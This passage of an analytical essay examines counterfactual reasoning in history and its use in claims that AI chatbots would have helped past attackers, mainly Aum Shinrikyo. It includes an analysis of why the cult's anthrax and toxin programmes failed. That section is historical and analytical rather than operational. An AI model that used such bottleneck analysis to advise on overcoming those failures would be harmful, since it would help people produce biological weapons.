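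Lebow makes the same complaint about narrower rules. Fearon proposed limiting counterfactuals to cases where the cause is close to the effect in time and space and changes little else. The political scientist Steven Weber replied that researchers who knew enough to identify such cases would no longer need counterfactuals. The historian Niall Ferguson would allow only alternatives that people at the time considered and recorded. Ferguson's rule would exclude asking what would have happened if Franz Ferdinand's procession had stayed on its route, because nobody involved considered that the decision might change the century.

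Much of Lebow's disagreement with stricter scholars is about what counterfactuals are for. Fearon and Elster want to use them to test theories, so they need consequences they can demonstrate. Lebow mostly wants to make scholars more aware of chance and of their own assumptions, and for this he considers clear, complete and consistent reasoning more important than agreement with outside evidence.

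Lebow therefore accepts two kinds of imaginary world. A "plausible world" has to seem realistic, and the change must have a real probability of leading to the claimed outcome. Franz Ferdinand's survival passes the first test, but an author who says it would have prevented the war still has to show how. A "miracle world" can be impossible. In one example, Lebow supposes that the Bosnians had been blue-nosed dolphins and says that NATO would not have let anyone slaughter them. The example makes people ask whether NATO would have acted sooner for victims who attracted more sympathy in the West.

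A world without nuclear weapons is also a miracle world, because it would require huge changes to scientific and political history. John Mueller imagined such a world to argue that the superpowers would have avoided war even without the weapons. Scholars can use it to test an explanation of the peace, but not to forecast what the Cold War would have been like.

For plausible worlds, Lebow lists eight criteria. Four of them come from Tetlock and Belkin's six or are variants of them.

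| Subject of the criterion | Tetlock and Belkin | Lebow |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Specify antecedent and consequent | The same, plus the conditions the antecedent needs |
| Cotenability | Principles must fit each other and the antecedent | The antecedent must not undercut the principles |
| Enabling changes | No separate criterion | Changes needed to bring about the antecedent must not undercut it |
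| Minimal rewrite | Alter as few established facts as possible | The same where possible, but the nature of a change matters more than the number |
| Theory | Agree with established theory | State which theories, findings or assumptions the argument uses |
| Statistical patterns | Agree with established patterns | No separate criterion |
| Projectability | Check the principles against other observations | No separate criterion |
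| Long chains | No separate criterion | Account for the falling probability of each added step |
| Side effects | No separate criterion | Consider what else the antecedent would change |
| Later developments | No separate criterion | Consider what could undo the outcome |

An antecedent can look like a small change but depend on conditions that were unlikely at the time. Some historians have argued that timely public health measures could have saved many lives during the Black Death in fourteenth-century Europe. But towns would have had to believe that people could influence the spread of disease, and they would have needed the power to restrict trade against the wishes of rich merchants. Lebow considers both conditions unrealistic for the period.

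The criterion on long chains follows from the fact that the probabilities of the steps multiply. Lebow imagines that Mozart lived to 65 and founded a new artistic style, which weakened romanticism and nationalism so much that Europe avoided the world wars and the Holocaust. If a chain has five steps, and each has an even chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a probability of (½)⁵, or about 3%. With eight steps, it is about 0.4%. Even if each of the eight steps has a 90% chance, the probability of the whole chain is only 43%.

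History could still have turned out differently. If Mozart had lived longer, the world could easily have been unlike this one, even though any *particular* alternative is improbable. Lebow therefore asks authors to state whether they are claiming a specific outcome, a type of outcome or only some difference from what happened.

Side effects are a problem for Mueller, who goes through the real events of the Cold War, including the missile crisis, to see whether nuclear weapons made a difference. Without nuclear weapons, Khrushchev would have had little reason to send missiles to Cuba, since conventional ones could not have deterred an American invasion and might have provoked it. Later developments can also cancel a change. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think the Spanish Armada of 1588 came close to landing an army that would almost certainly have conquered England. But they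 also think Spain would soon have lost England again, because its empire was already overextended and the next king was much less capable.

Lebow's list is better than the earlier one at catching stories that leave out their own consequences. It is weaker on evidence because it drops statistical consistency and projectability as separate criteria, and these two most directly involve checking the argument against other cases. Dropping them is reasonable if the aim is to broaden a scholar's imagination, but they are among the most useful criteria for someone who wants to base an estimate on the counterfactual.

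### Choosing the change and following its consequences

Most of these rules concern the antecedent, but Virmajoki (2024) argues in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals. Clarifying Confusions* that scholars have exaggerated this part of the problem. An author can simply stipulate the change as a "surgical intervention", an idea from the philosopher James Woodward. Such an intervention alters one thing and has no separate effect on anything else that matters to the outcome.

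If a barometer's reading drops because the air pressure has fallen, for example, a storm is likely to follow. If someone pushes the needle down, the weather doesn't change. Only pushing the needle shows whether the barometer *causes* storms, and how likely anyone is to do so doesn't matter. Virmajoki concludes that even a far-fetched antecedent can be legitimate when the purpose is to find out what depends on what.

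Following the consequences is harder. It takes general principles about how people and institutions behave, and each step needs more of them. Sometimes one is enough. For example, a reader can usually tell from an article whether an earlier one influenced it. To work out whether a scientific community would have accepted an idea sooner if its members had been younger, a historian needs a principle about age and open-mindedness, data on ages and a close study of the debate. Working out how twentieth-century physics would have developed without Einstein takes all this and a philosophical view of why scientists accept theories. Each change also has many effects, which have effects of their own, and chance events can interfere from outside. Virmajoki accepts that such arguments rarely end in agreement.

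Noel Hendrickson, a philosopher who taught reasoning methods to future intelligence analysts, takes nearly the opposite view of the antecedent in the U.S. Army War College's *Counterfactual Reasoning* (2008). In Hendrickson's experience, beginners rush to the consequences before deciding what they are supposing. "If Iran had nuclear weapons" could mean that Iran developed them alone, stole the technology or bought materials on the black market, in each case with or without serious UN sanctions. Each history suggests different intentions and therefore different behaviour afterwards.

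Hendrickson's method begins with this back-story. The analyst prefers one that is short, starts from a fairly probable event and needs few separate changes. Before considering outcomes, the analyst goes through what really happened (or what forecasters expect) between the antecedent and the period of interest, and keeps whatever would still have been likely.

Virmajoki and Hendrickson disagree less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Virmajoki asks how much difference a single factor makes, which can be answered by stipulating a change in that factor and ignoring what caused it. Hendrickson asks what would really have happened, and there the cause matters because it would have brought other changes with it. Uplift is the kind of difference Virmajoki asks about, but "the attack would have succeeded" is a claim about a whole course of events.

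Hendrickson also considers the standards of social science too weak for decisions, because a claim can be plausible enough for scholars to discuss but not to guide a strategy. Philosophers often reserve "would" for outcomes that follow in every case consistent with the story, and use "might" for outcomes that follow in at least one. This doesn't help a decision maker, because hardly any interesting outcome meets the standard for "would" and almost every outcome meets the standard for "might". Hendrickson instead requires an estimated probability for "would" claims, and uses "might" for outcomes whose probability is more than trivial but can't be estimated. The published AI rewrites give no probabilities, so at best they are "might" claims.

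The guide also warns against joining counterfactuals into a chain. Even if "if X, then Y" and "if Y, then Z" are both true, "if X, then Z" may be false. Suppose a beginner would have made good dough with a chatbot's help, and the loaf would have risen if the dough had been good. Someone who accepts the second claim may be picturing a beginner who has taken a class and so also knows how to use the oven. The beginner with the chatbot may make good dough but not know how to bake it. An argument that AI would have led to better instructions, and that better instructions would have led to a working result, has the same weakness unless both steps are about the same people in the same circumstances.

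### Richard Evans and wishful thinking

Some historians doubt that any set of rules can make historical "what if" claims credible. Richard Evans wrote in *Altered Pasts* (2013) that "wishful thinking is everywhere in the world of historical counterfactual". Levy quotes this line alongside Carr's older complaints that writers chose their turning points arbitrarily, speculated about what followed and reached conclusions that suited their politics. Political scientists call the results "counterfactuals of convenience".

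The charge fits some counterfactuals, such as Ferguson's suggestion that if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, even for a few weeks, continental Europe could have become something like today's European Union. For this to happen, Germany would have had to defeat France and Russia, run the continent in a way that benefited its neighbours, want no further conquests and eventually become liberal and peaceful. Lebow, who defends counterfactual history, calls the suggestion "outlandish" because Ferguson doesn't explain how a German victory would have led to a peaceful union.

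Virmajoki replies that Evans can't reject counterfactuals while accepting that historians can explain why things happened, because an explanation has to include some idea of what would have made the outcome different. In 2016, Evans had tried to separate counterfactuals from causal explanation, using Fogel's work on railroads. On his reading, Fogel removed the railroads from a statistical model to measure their contribution, rather than imagining an alternative timeline in which America had no trains.

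Virmajoki is right that Fogel's calculation is still counterfactual. But Evans's distinction is worth keeping, because estimating one factor's contribution takes far fewer assumptions than narrating what would have happened next. Virmajoki's reply shows that historians need some counterfactuals, but it doesn't make the long counterfactual narratives that Evans mainly criticizes any more reliable.

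Evans also objects that authors ignore the chance events that might have disrupted their imaginary timelines. Virmajoki answers that if chance matters so much, historians need counterfactuals to find out where it mattered. That is a reason to ask what would have happened if it had rained on a particular day, but it doesn't enable anyone to predict the next hundred days of the imagined timeline.

A more practical reply is that bias is easier to detect when authors state their principles. Someone who argues that resolve would have stopped Hitler should be willing to apply the same principle to Khrushchev, even if the result is less welcome. Bias can also favour a darker version of the past, because a writer who wants to warn people has a reason to prefer the frightening version, just as a sceptic has a reason to prefer the reassuring one.

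### What the criteria can and cannot do

The criteria work best against a claim like Ferguson's that "a more militaristic Germany might have averted the First World War". The idea is that a larger army would have made German leaders feel safer, and so less inclined to fight while they still had a chance of winning. Lebow finds several faults in this argument. Ferguson himself describes the extra military spending as "politically impossible" in 1913, so German politics would have had to be different for the larger army to exist. France and Russia would probably have responded, and if each had expanded its army by half as much as Germany, the German generals would have been no better off. Ferguson also gives no reason to think that a stronger Germany would have been more peaceful.

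A reader can find these faults without special knowledge of what would have happened, by asking what the change requires, what else it would alter and which principle leads to the outcome. Such faults discredit the argument, but its conclusion may still be true. Elster's objection about early motor cars undermined one of Fogel's supporting claims, but it didn't show that Fogel was wrong about economic growth.

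Lebow writes that his list of criteria can weed out poor counterfactuals but cannot validate a plausible one. Levy quotes Goodman's reason, that a counterfactual "can never be subjected to any direct empirical test". Projectability comes closest to a test, but it tests only the principle the counterfactual relies on. A principle that holds in every case anyone has checked might still have failed in the counterfactual case.

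Two incompatible claims can also both pass these tests. "A larger army would have made Germany more cautious" and "a larger army would have made Germany more aggressive" are equally clear and have the same antecedent, and each rests on a reasonable idea about human behaviour. Levy recommends testing a counterfactual explicitly against its competitors, so that an author has to explain why one outcome is more likely than another, not just show that it is possible. This helps, but the comparison may not settle which outcome is more likely. Lebow himself concludes only that, with a larger German army, war seems "at least as likely" as restraint.

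## Can AI be put into the past while everything else stays the same?

The published criteria work best on small changes, such as a driver's wrong turn. Giving AI to a past group is a larger change, even though it adds only one tool to one group. Nobody could have had a chatbot when Aum attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, because language models learn from vast amounts of digital text, much of it from the web, and run on chips that did not exist then. A plausible world, in Lebow's sense, has to respect what was technologically possible at the time, so a 1995 with chatbots is a miracle world.

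Levy adds a corollary to the minimal-rewrite rule, which is that a rewrite is better the more likely its antecedent was beforehand. A rewrite in which Franz Ferdinand survives his visit to Sarajevo does well on this test, because he was more likely to survive it than to die. The corollary makes the problem worse for AI rewrites, because there was no chance that Aum would have a language model.

An author could try to write a history in which the technology arrived early. Weinryb, quoted by Corfield in *counterfactual*, wanted something similar from Fogel, who imagined the America of 1890 without railroads. Weinryb thought Fogel should have started around 1830, when railroads reached the United States, and looked for a branching point that led to an 1890 without them. He calls this "a huge task". For a chatbot to exist in 1995, history would have to branch decades earlier, with faster progress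 in computing, and Aum might not exist in the Japan that resulted.

Expecting this of everyone who writes a sentence about Aum and AI would be unreasonable. But they still have to decide how much of the modern world to put into the past along with AI, and hardly any of them mention that choice.

### Stalin's purge with a predictive policing tool

Varajidás (2025) is the most open about this choice. In *The Great Terror on steroids*, Varajidás asks what would have changed if Stalin's officials had had AI when they purged the Communist Party of alleged Trotskyists. The AI is the "sole departure" from the historical record, and Varajidás assumes that it arrives ready to use, without the technological infrastructure that could have led to its creation.

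The study begins with the real campaign. In December 1934, a former party member shot Sergei Kirov, one of Stalin's closest associates. Nikolai Yezhov, who helped lead the investigation, blamed former members of the party's left opposition. Stalin ordered a party purge, then twice replaced it with a stricter one after Yezhov complained that regional and local leaders were protecting their own people. When civil war broke out in Spain in July 1936, reports persuaded Stalin that dissident communists had helped cause it. He then widened the purge into a campaign against everyone he considered a Trotskyist.

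Party officials drew up lists of suspects from archives, earlier purge hearings and new sessions of criticism and self-criticism. The political police, the NKVD, arrested and interrogated the people on the lists, partly to find accomplices, whom they then arrested too. As the terror spread beyond the party, overworked officers and untrained helpers invented cases and tortured people into confessing. Stalin stopped the campaigns in November 1938 and made Yezhov a scapegoat. A commission later reported that such abuses had affected almost all of the campaigns since the summer of 1936.

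Varajidás gives the officials a neural network in July 1936. It has learned from thousands of profiles of communists around the world, each labelled "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy" based on how the person behaved in a crisis. It estimates how closely a party member resembles people who turned out to be disloyal, using details such as birthplace, jobs, travel and foreign contacts.

This would have had some advantages for the organisers. They could have screened the whole party quickly once clerks had converted the files. They could also have dropped most interrogations, which would have meant fewer forced accusations and fewer arrests based on them.

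But the tool would have learned from bad records. Members lied about their pasts, officials altered files, and each country's party had its own idea of disloyalty. Some foreign communists may even have counted as disloyal for supporting Stalin before he had won. It would also have missed causes of resentment specific to the Soviet Union, such as losing relatives in the forced collectivisation of farms. Officials could not have explained to Stalin why it picked one person and not another, and he might have suspected enemies in the police of tampering with the files to change its results.

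Varajidás concludes that there would probably have been much less terror, but that it would still have been partly random. The first conclusion depends on the tool's error rate, which the study doesn't give. Suppose officials had screened a million people, 1% of them disloyal, and the tool had judged 95% of both the loyal and the disloyal correctly. It would have flagged 9,500 disloyal people and 49,500 loyal ones. The interrogations would probably have continued too, because the NKVD wanted the names of accomplices, and a score for each person doesn't show who was working with whom.

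The study ends with a conjecture that Stalin's leadership would probably have preferred the purge as it happened to one in which a machine chose the victims. The real purge forced members to watch and denounce each other, which made the survivors complicit in the leadership's crimes and even grateful to it. A machine would have left ordinary members with little to do.

### Is this one change or many?

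The rewrite is arguably minimal because Varajidás adds one tool and leaves the people, institutions and motives as they were. The files are real, because the party usually required its members to write autobiographical sketches. Virmajoki's defence of stipulated changes also applies. If the aim is to learn which parts of the purge depended on human judgement, it doesn't matter how the tool got there, just as it doesn't matter who pushed the barometer needle.

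The objection is that the tool can't work in the world Varajidás puts it in, because it needs computers, electricity to run them and people who know how to use them. Varajidás sets these requirements aside but then brings some of them back by mentioning programmers who design the network, supervisors who correct it during training and saboteurs who understand it well enough to deceive it.

This counterfactual also has a cotenability problem. Stalin launched the purge partly because he expected a war with the capitalist powers surrounding the Soviet Union. He might have had less to fear if the Soviet Union alone had had neural networks in 1936, and more if his enemies had had them as well. Adding neural networks might therefore have removed the motive for the purge, much as Castro's Cuba might not have survived a Nixon presidency.

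Varajidás also assumes that officials would have trusted the tool because communists had faith in technology, a view it calls "somewhat stereotypical". But enthusiasm for tractors and dams is weak evidence that officials would have trusted a tool that produced accusations against their colleagues with no way to explain them.

Adding AI to the past and changing nothing else is defensible for a narrow claim about one task, such as drawing up the lists. Those lists came from files that existed, and a reader can work out how a tool with known faults would have processed them. It is not defensible for a claim about how the whole campaign would have gone, because that depends too much on how else a Soviet Union with neural networks would have differed from the real one. The conjecture about the leadership's preference holds up best, since nearly all the evidence for it comes from the real purge.

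### Two readings of "Aum with a chatbot"

"Aum with a chatbot" can mean two things, and each has a different baseline. The first is a modern chatbot in the Japan of the 1990s. Sandbrink uses this reading when he gives ChatGPT to Aum's lead scientist, and so does Transformer in its scenario of the cult with the AI models of 2026. The second is a group like Aum in the present, which is closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by "similar groups".

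| | Modern chatbot in the 1990s | Similar group today |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline tools | Libraries, journals and recruited experts | The same, plus search engines and online video |
| Safeguards | Unclear, as no company runs the chatbot | The model may refuse, and its provider may notice the requests |
| Surveillance | Methods of the 1990s | Today's methods and digital records |
| Defenders | No AI | AI of their own |
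| The group | Real and documented | Imaginary, and like Aum in ways the author has to specify |

The bakers from the first example show how much the baseline matters. With a search engine, 40 beginners in 100 made a good loaf, and with a chatbot, 50 did. Suppose that only 25 would have managed it with a 1990s cookbook. If the chatbot works as well in the 1990s as it does now, the uplift ratio there is 50 ÷ 25 = 2, compared with 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 today. The larger figure is a product of two changes:

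50/25 = (40/25) × (50/40) = 1.6 × 1.25.

The search engine accounts for the factor of 1.6 and the chatbot for only 1.25. Anyone who compares Aum in 1995 with a similar group that has AI today wrongly credits AI with everything the internet had already changed. Even the 50 may be too high for the 1990s, since a modern chatbot might tell the baker to watch a video or order a special flour online, which the baker couldn't have done then.

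Modern defences further complicate the present-day reading. If half of all ovens break down whatever the baker does, successes fall from 40 to 20 with a search engine and from 50 to 25 with a chatbot. The ratio is still 1.25, but the difference shrinks from ten loaves to five. Surveillance that catches groups with and without AI equally often would have the same effect. A chatbot that refuses to help lowers only the figure for people who rely on it, so it reduces the ratio as well as the difference. Defenders' AI could reduce both or only the difference, depending on whether it is better at stopping the groups that use AI.

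The present-day reading is more useful to AI companies. The baselines OpenAI and Anthropic mention date from the 2020s, so an estimate set in the 1990s will probably be too high for their purposes. The present-day reading also follows the minimal-rewrite rule better, because giving a group a chatbot today requires no change to the history of technology.

But moving the group also loses much of the evidence that made the past case attractive. Aum's members, money and relations with the police depended on conditions in Japan in the 1980s and 1990s. A writer who moves the cult to 2026 has to decide which of these would be the same, and can't settle that with records from 1995.

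### The same difficulty in future scenarios

*Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age* (Johnson, 2022) avoids the anachronism by setting AI in future crises. The approach comes from the political scientist Steven Weber, who called it a "counterfactual history of the future". An author inserts a change at a chosen moment and works out what would follow, as with a counterfactual about the past. Under Johnson's adaptation of Tetlock and Belkin's criteria, the technology must already exist or be expected soon, and the chain of events should be short. Johnson gives no probabilities, arguing that statistical models can't capture how states interact in a crisis.

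Johnson warns against "surgical" counterfactuals, which change one condition and hold everything else constant. World politics is too interconnected for that, so an author should specify what else might change and how those changes would affect the outcome.

The article's three scenarios don't quite follow this advice. In one, China holds a nuclear exercise directed at Taiwan, and the United States uses AI-assisted hacking to find out whether the exercise is preparation for a real strike. China discovers the intrusion, takes it for the start of an attack and puts its nuclear forces on high alert. Johnson concludes that, "all things being equal", these events could not have happened without the new technologies. He ends the other two scenarios, about a cyberattack by a third party and a disinformation campaign, with a slightly weaker claim that uses the same phrase. Yet one of the article's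 stated aims is to go beyond "all other things being equal".

Without AI-assisted hacking, the United States would still have spies and human hackers, and its leaders would still want to know what the exercise meant. They might find out safely, or they might guess wrong and cause a different crisis. The scenario also includes a military stand-off and command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional weapons, so a reader can't separate AI's share of the danger from theirs. Johnson describes the scenarios as illustrative, and they show how such a crisis might develop. Johnson also uses them to support the hypothesis that new technology makes nuclear escalation more likely, but they can't support it because Johnson wrote the technology into each story as a cause.

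### Would the group have sought, trusted and used it?

A group can have access to a tool and never use it. The gain from access is the gain among users multiplied by the share of people who use the tool. If a chatbot adds 20 good loaves for every 100 bakers who use it, but only 30 in 100 use it, offering it to 100 bakers adds six good loaves. In most rewrites, the group's use of the AI is an unstated assumption.

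*Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, published in Technology's Stories, warns against a "fetishism that endows technology with agency", which hides the interests that shape technological choices. The claim "AI would have made the attack succeed" invites this mistake because it makes AI the subject and leaves out the people who would have had to ask it for help and act on the answer.

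The back-story that Hendrickson recommends is useful here because the way a group gets AI affects what else would change. The group might use a public chatbot, run a freely available model on its own computers or recruit someone to modify one. The provider of a public chatbot may keep records of the group's questions, a risk that a secretive leader might refuse to take. A group that runs its own model avoids that risk but needs technical skill, and people with that skill might have got further than others even without AI.

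People in the past might have trusted AI too much or too little. Varajidás expects that some Soviet officials would have followed even the tool's worst forecasts, while others would have overruled it because they preferred their own intuition. It is even harder to predict how people in 1995 would have treated a chatbot. They would have had no experience of its mistakes and no reviews to read, so they might have dismissed it as a toy or believed everything it told them. A group today would know roughly what chatbots are good at, and its members might already use them for ordinary work. Assuming that the group would use AI is therefore much safer in the present-day reading.

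Even if an AI tool is trusted, the people in charge may not want it. If Varajidás is right about Stalin, the leadership would have turned down a more orderly purge because the disorderly one served other purposes. Leaders of violent groups may also care about loyalty, secrecy or their own authority as much as about results, so some may not want their subordinates to have better advice.

### Asking a language model to play the part

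Nobody can rerun the past, so a writer might ask a language model to play the members of a past group and see what these simulated members do with an AI assistant. But the model has learned from accounts of what happened next.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether telling models to ignore later knowledge works. They gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some about events before the models' training data ended and the rest about later events, and told them to use only what people knew before 2023. If the models had obeyed, they should have done about equally well on both sets. They did better on the events they could have learned about, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap overall and 33% for politics and geopolitics.

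The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the end of 2024. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of the period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 did slightly better than DeepSeek, so general ability doesn't explain the difference.

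Models can use knowledge from after the cutoff without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so reading that reasoning isn't a reliable check. Li and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length mentioned nothing from after the cutoff in 98.8% of cases, yet leaked more knowledge into their forecasts than the other models. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) gives one reason why telling models to ignore later knowledge fails: they can't reliably judge which parts of their knowledge are too recent.

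However, good forecasts about the past aren't always a sign of leakage. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, asked models about past American economic growth, giving them only a date. Models trained only on earlier text could not have memorized the answers, but some still scored up to 0.64 by using general expectations about dates and eras, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Most modern models scored higher than these models, and that difference is the evidence of leakage.

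Leakage also affects fiction, where there is no right answer to remember. Data & Society's *Can We Run Experiments on History with AI?* (2026) follows a literary scholar who asked a model for the opening of a prize-worthy novel from 2005 and then for one from 2015. The differences between the two openings didn't clearly reflect how the world had changed. When the scholar asked for one from the 1920s, the model's modern safeguards kept it from reproducing the open racism of the period. A model asked to play a violent group in the 1990s might also refuse some actions, and its refusals would then look like the group's own choices.

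Some researchers instead train models only on old text. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes one trained on text from 1800 to 1875, because models with modern training "inevitably import knowledge unavailable to those periods". But in *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) couldn't guarantee that their historical texts contained nothing later, even after removing library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes. They mention an earlier model, supposedly limited to text from before 1931, that correctly named who was American president in 1936.

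Modern models are quickly getting better at imitating writing from the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could write passages that fit a particular setting between 1831 and 1930, on a scale where authentic passages average 90. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 26, GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4, and a model trained only on text from before 1931 scored 32.9. The newest models still overdo the period style, for instance by filling dialogue with "thee" and "thou" where they don't belong. But they can often identify such faults in their own writing, and Underwood and colleagues suspect that convincing historical chatbots may come from this kind of reflection rather than from keeping models ignorant of later events.

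In a rewrite of a past incident, the imagined people must not know what they did wrong. Aum Shinrikyo's failures are well documented, and a model asked to play its lead scientist has probably learned from accounts of them. The model might therefore ask the imaginary chatbot the question the real scientist never thought to ask, and the success that followed would come from hindsight.

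## Does the Aum Shinrikyo rewrite fit what is known about the case?

The rewrite fits the known facts only in part. Aum's biologists did lack knowledge and skill, but the cult had several other problems, and most published rewrites mention only one or two of them. This is a serious omission under the minimal-rewrite rule, because an author who gives the cult an AI system and changes nothing else has to keep its other problems. An author who leaves them out has changed much more of the past than they acknowledge.

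### What the cult had and what it did

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. It also attracted tens of thousands of followers in Russia, which may be why some sources give a much higher total. Few of these people knew about the weapons. Roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks and murders, and the ordinary members who helped staff the weapons facilities often didn't know what they were working on.

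The cult was rich. US Senate investigators estimated its total resources in 1995 at more than $1 billion, while the glossary published with Bleek's article gives $300 million to $1 billion. The cult was less well supplied with scientists. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but both of the cult's serious biological programmes relied on bacteria. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

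Asahara had been predicting an apocalypse since 1985. After the cult spent millions of dollars on its campaign in the 1990 parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes, it seems to have decided to bring the apocalypse about.

| Date | What happened | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990 | The cult releases what it believes to be a toxin at several sites | None |
| Autumn 1990 | Police arrest three leaders for land fraud, and the cult dismantles its weapons facilities | |
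| 1992 | The cult restarts its biological work, now with anthrax | |
| 1993 | It releases anthrax material in Tokyo | Possibly some birds and pets |
| 1993 | It returns to the toxin and attacks individuals and a subway station | None |
| 1994 | It releases a nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto | Deaths and injuries |
| March 1995 | It releases a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway | Deaths and injuries |

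Even the number of attacks is uncertain. The glossary counts six biological and twelve chemical attacks between 1990 and 1995, and only one of the six biological attacks involved anthrax. Bleek's own account describes several separate anthrax releases, so the total depends on whether those releases count as one attack or several.

The two nerve-agent attacks killed 20 people in total, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The published rewrites give different tolls for the subway attack alone, as do other sources. The glossary gives 12 deaths and 1,039 injuries. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* gives 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries. The newspaper columnist David Ignatius, quoted in Wittes's *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), gives 13 deaths and 6,252 injuries.

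The death tolls may differ because some victims died long after the attack. The injury counts are harder to reconcile, and the choice between them can determine whether a rewrite describes any extra harm. If an author imagined that AI had raised the number of injured to 6,000, the imaginary attack would have injured about six times as many people as the real one by the glossary's count, but slightly fewer by Ignatius's.

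### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what the public knows about the biological programmes comes from one study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They exchanged letters with former leaders of the cult and interviewed them. The prison interviews began in 2008, according to Fox News' *Study*. Before then, according to Bleek, apparently nobody had questioned the key members in detail about the biological work, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons that had hurt people.

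The courts had similar priorities. Japan's Supreme Court upheld Endo's death sentence in November 2011, ending more than 16 years of Aum trials, according to a Yomiuri Shimbun report quoted in Facts and Details' *Trials of Aum Shinrokyo Cult Members and Fate of the Cult*. He was sentenced for his part in various incidents, including the subway attack. A verdict like this establishes who was responsible for killing people, but it doesn't explain why Endo's biological weapons harmed nobody.

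Endo knew more about the failures than anyone, and he refused to talk to Danzig's team. Other key members said they didn't know where he had obtained his anthrax. Japan executed him in 2018, so this gap is probably permanent. The people who talked were recalling events from 15 or more years earlier, and some of them were on death row. One member remembered the cult producing so much material that Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, recommends taking the recollection "with a grain of salt". Danzig and colleagues call their assessment "burdened with gaps and uncertainties" in the list of observations that Wittes reprints.

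### Why the biological programmes failed

The best-supported explanation for the failure of both programmes is unsuitable starting material, which Bleek considers the most likely cause. Physical evidence supports this for anthrax. Police took samples in 1993 after neighbours complained about a smell, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Scientists later identified the strain as harmless. In 2010, at the request of Danzig's team, one of them analysed it again and found that it closely matched a strain held at the university where Endo had studied.

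The toxin programme left no such sample, so the cause of its failure has to be inferred from its results. A cult member fell into a production tank, nearly drowned and showed no sign of illness afterwards. Tests on animals showed no clear effect either. These facts are good evidence that the product was harmless, but several mistakes could have made it so, and poor starting material is only one of them.

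The evidence for missing knowledge is more mixed. According to Global Security Newswire, Danzig said at the study's launch that Endo was a virologist, not a bacteriologist. Sandbrink mentions a misunderstanding about the toxin, which would be the clearest example of a gap in knowledge. But Endo never gave Danzig's team his own account, and Bleek doesn't list this misunderstanding among the possible causes. The cult's crude methods are consistent with such a misunderstanding, but also with carelessness or haste.

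Two key members of the cult indicated that the people working on anthrax knew their strain was harmless and planned to make it dangerous. If they were right, the cult was attempting something that Bleek considers "almost certainly beyond" its abilities. Some analysts had instead assumed that the cult acquired the harmless strain by mistake, perhaps through a clerical error, while others suspected a trial run or sabotage.

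Poor practical skill would explain that, and Danzig stressed this explanation at the launch. He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while someone with the right training can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon. Former members' accounts of accidents and contaminated batches fit this explanation. However, according to the observations Wittes reprinted, accidents also recurred in the chemical programme, which produced a working weapon, so accidents alone can't explain the biological failures.

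There is good evidence that secrecy and leadership distorted the work. Because the leaders did most of it themselves, few outsiders found out, but the programmes had fewer skills to draw on. Asahara's hierarchy made it easy to start and fund a weapons programme, then gave control to people with poor judgement about it. Senior members embellished their progress to please him. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) argues that a paranoid and fantasy-prone organisation is badly suited to the scientific judgement such work requires. Much of this evidence comes from former leaders, who were well placed to see the problems but had a motive to blame Asahara and the system around him.

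Fear of the police also disrupted the programmes. A key member recalled that after the arrests of 1990, the leaders thought a raid was imminent and took their facilities apart, although the police knew nothing about the weapons. Danzig and colleagues call the pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax" but conclude that merely expecting police action set the cult's work back. Fear of the police is a well-supported explanation for delays, but it explains the first failure less well, because the cult had already released its ineffective toxin in early 1990, months before the arrests.

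Comparing Aum's chemical and biological programmes helps a little in choosing between these explanations. Both had the same leader, the same funds and the same risk of police raids, but only the chemical programme succeeded. Bad leadership and fear of raids therefore can't fully explain the biological failures. They may still have contributed, since an organisation can be capable enough for an easier task but not for a harder one.

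Bleek concludes that the failure was "over determined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Even with suitable material, the cult would probably have struggled with production. If it had managed production, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to the agent. If they had avoided that too, the cult's crude methods would have made few outsiders ill, if any.

An AI system could provide a large uplift in this situation and still make hardly any difference to the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan needs four independent things to go right, each with a one in ten chance. The plan would succeed once in 10,000 attempts. If AI raised one of those chances to nine in ten, the plan would succeed nine times in 10,000, which is a ninefold uplift, but it would still almost certainly fail.

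If the same lack of skill caused Aum trouble at several stages, one good adviser might have helped with all of them. This is a reasonable defence of the rewrite, but not all the connections between Aum's problems favour it. Secrecy limited whose skills the cult could use, and the leaders' fear of being traced, which a chatbot would not have reduced, limited where they were willing to look for material.

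### Changing one thing at a time

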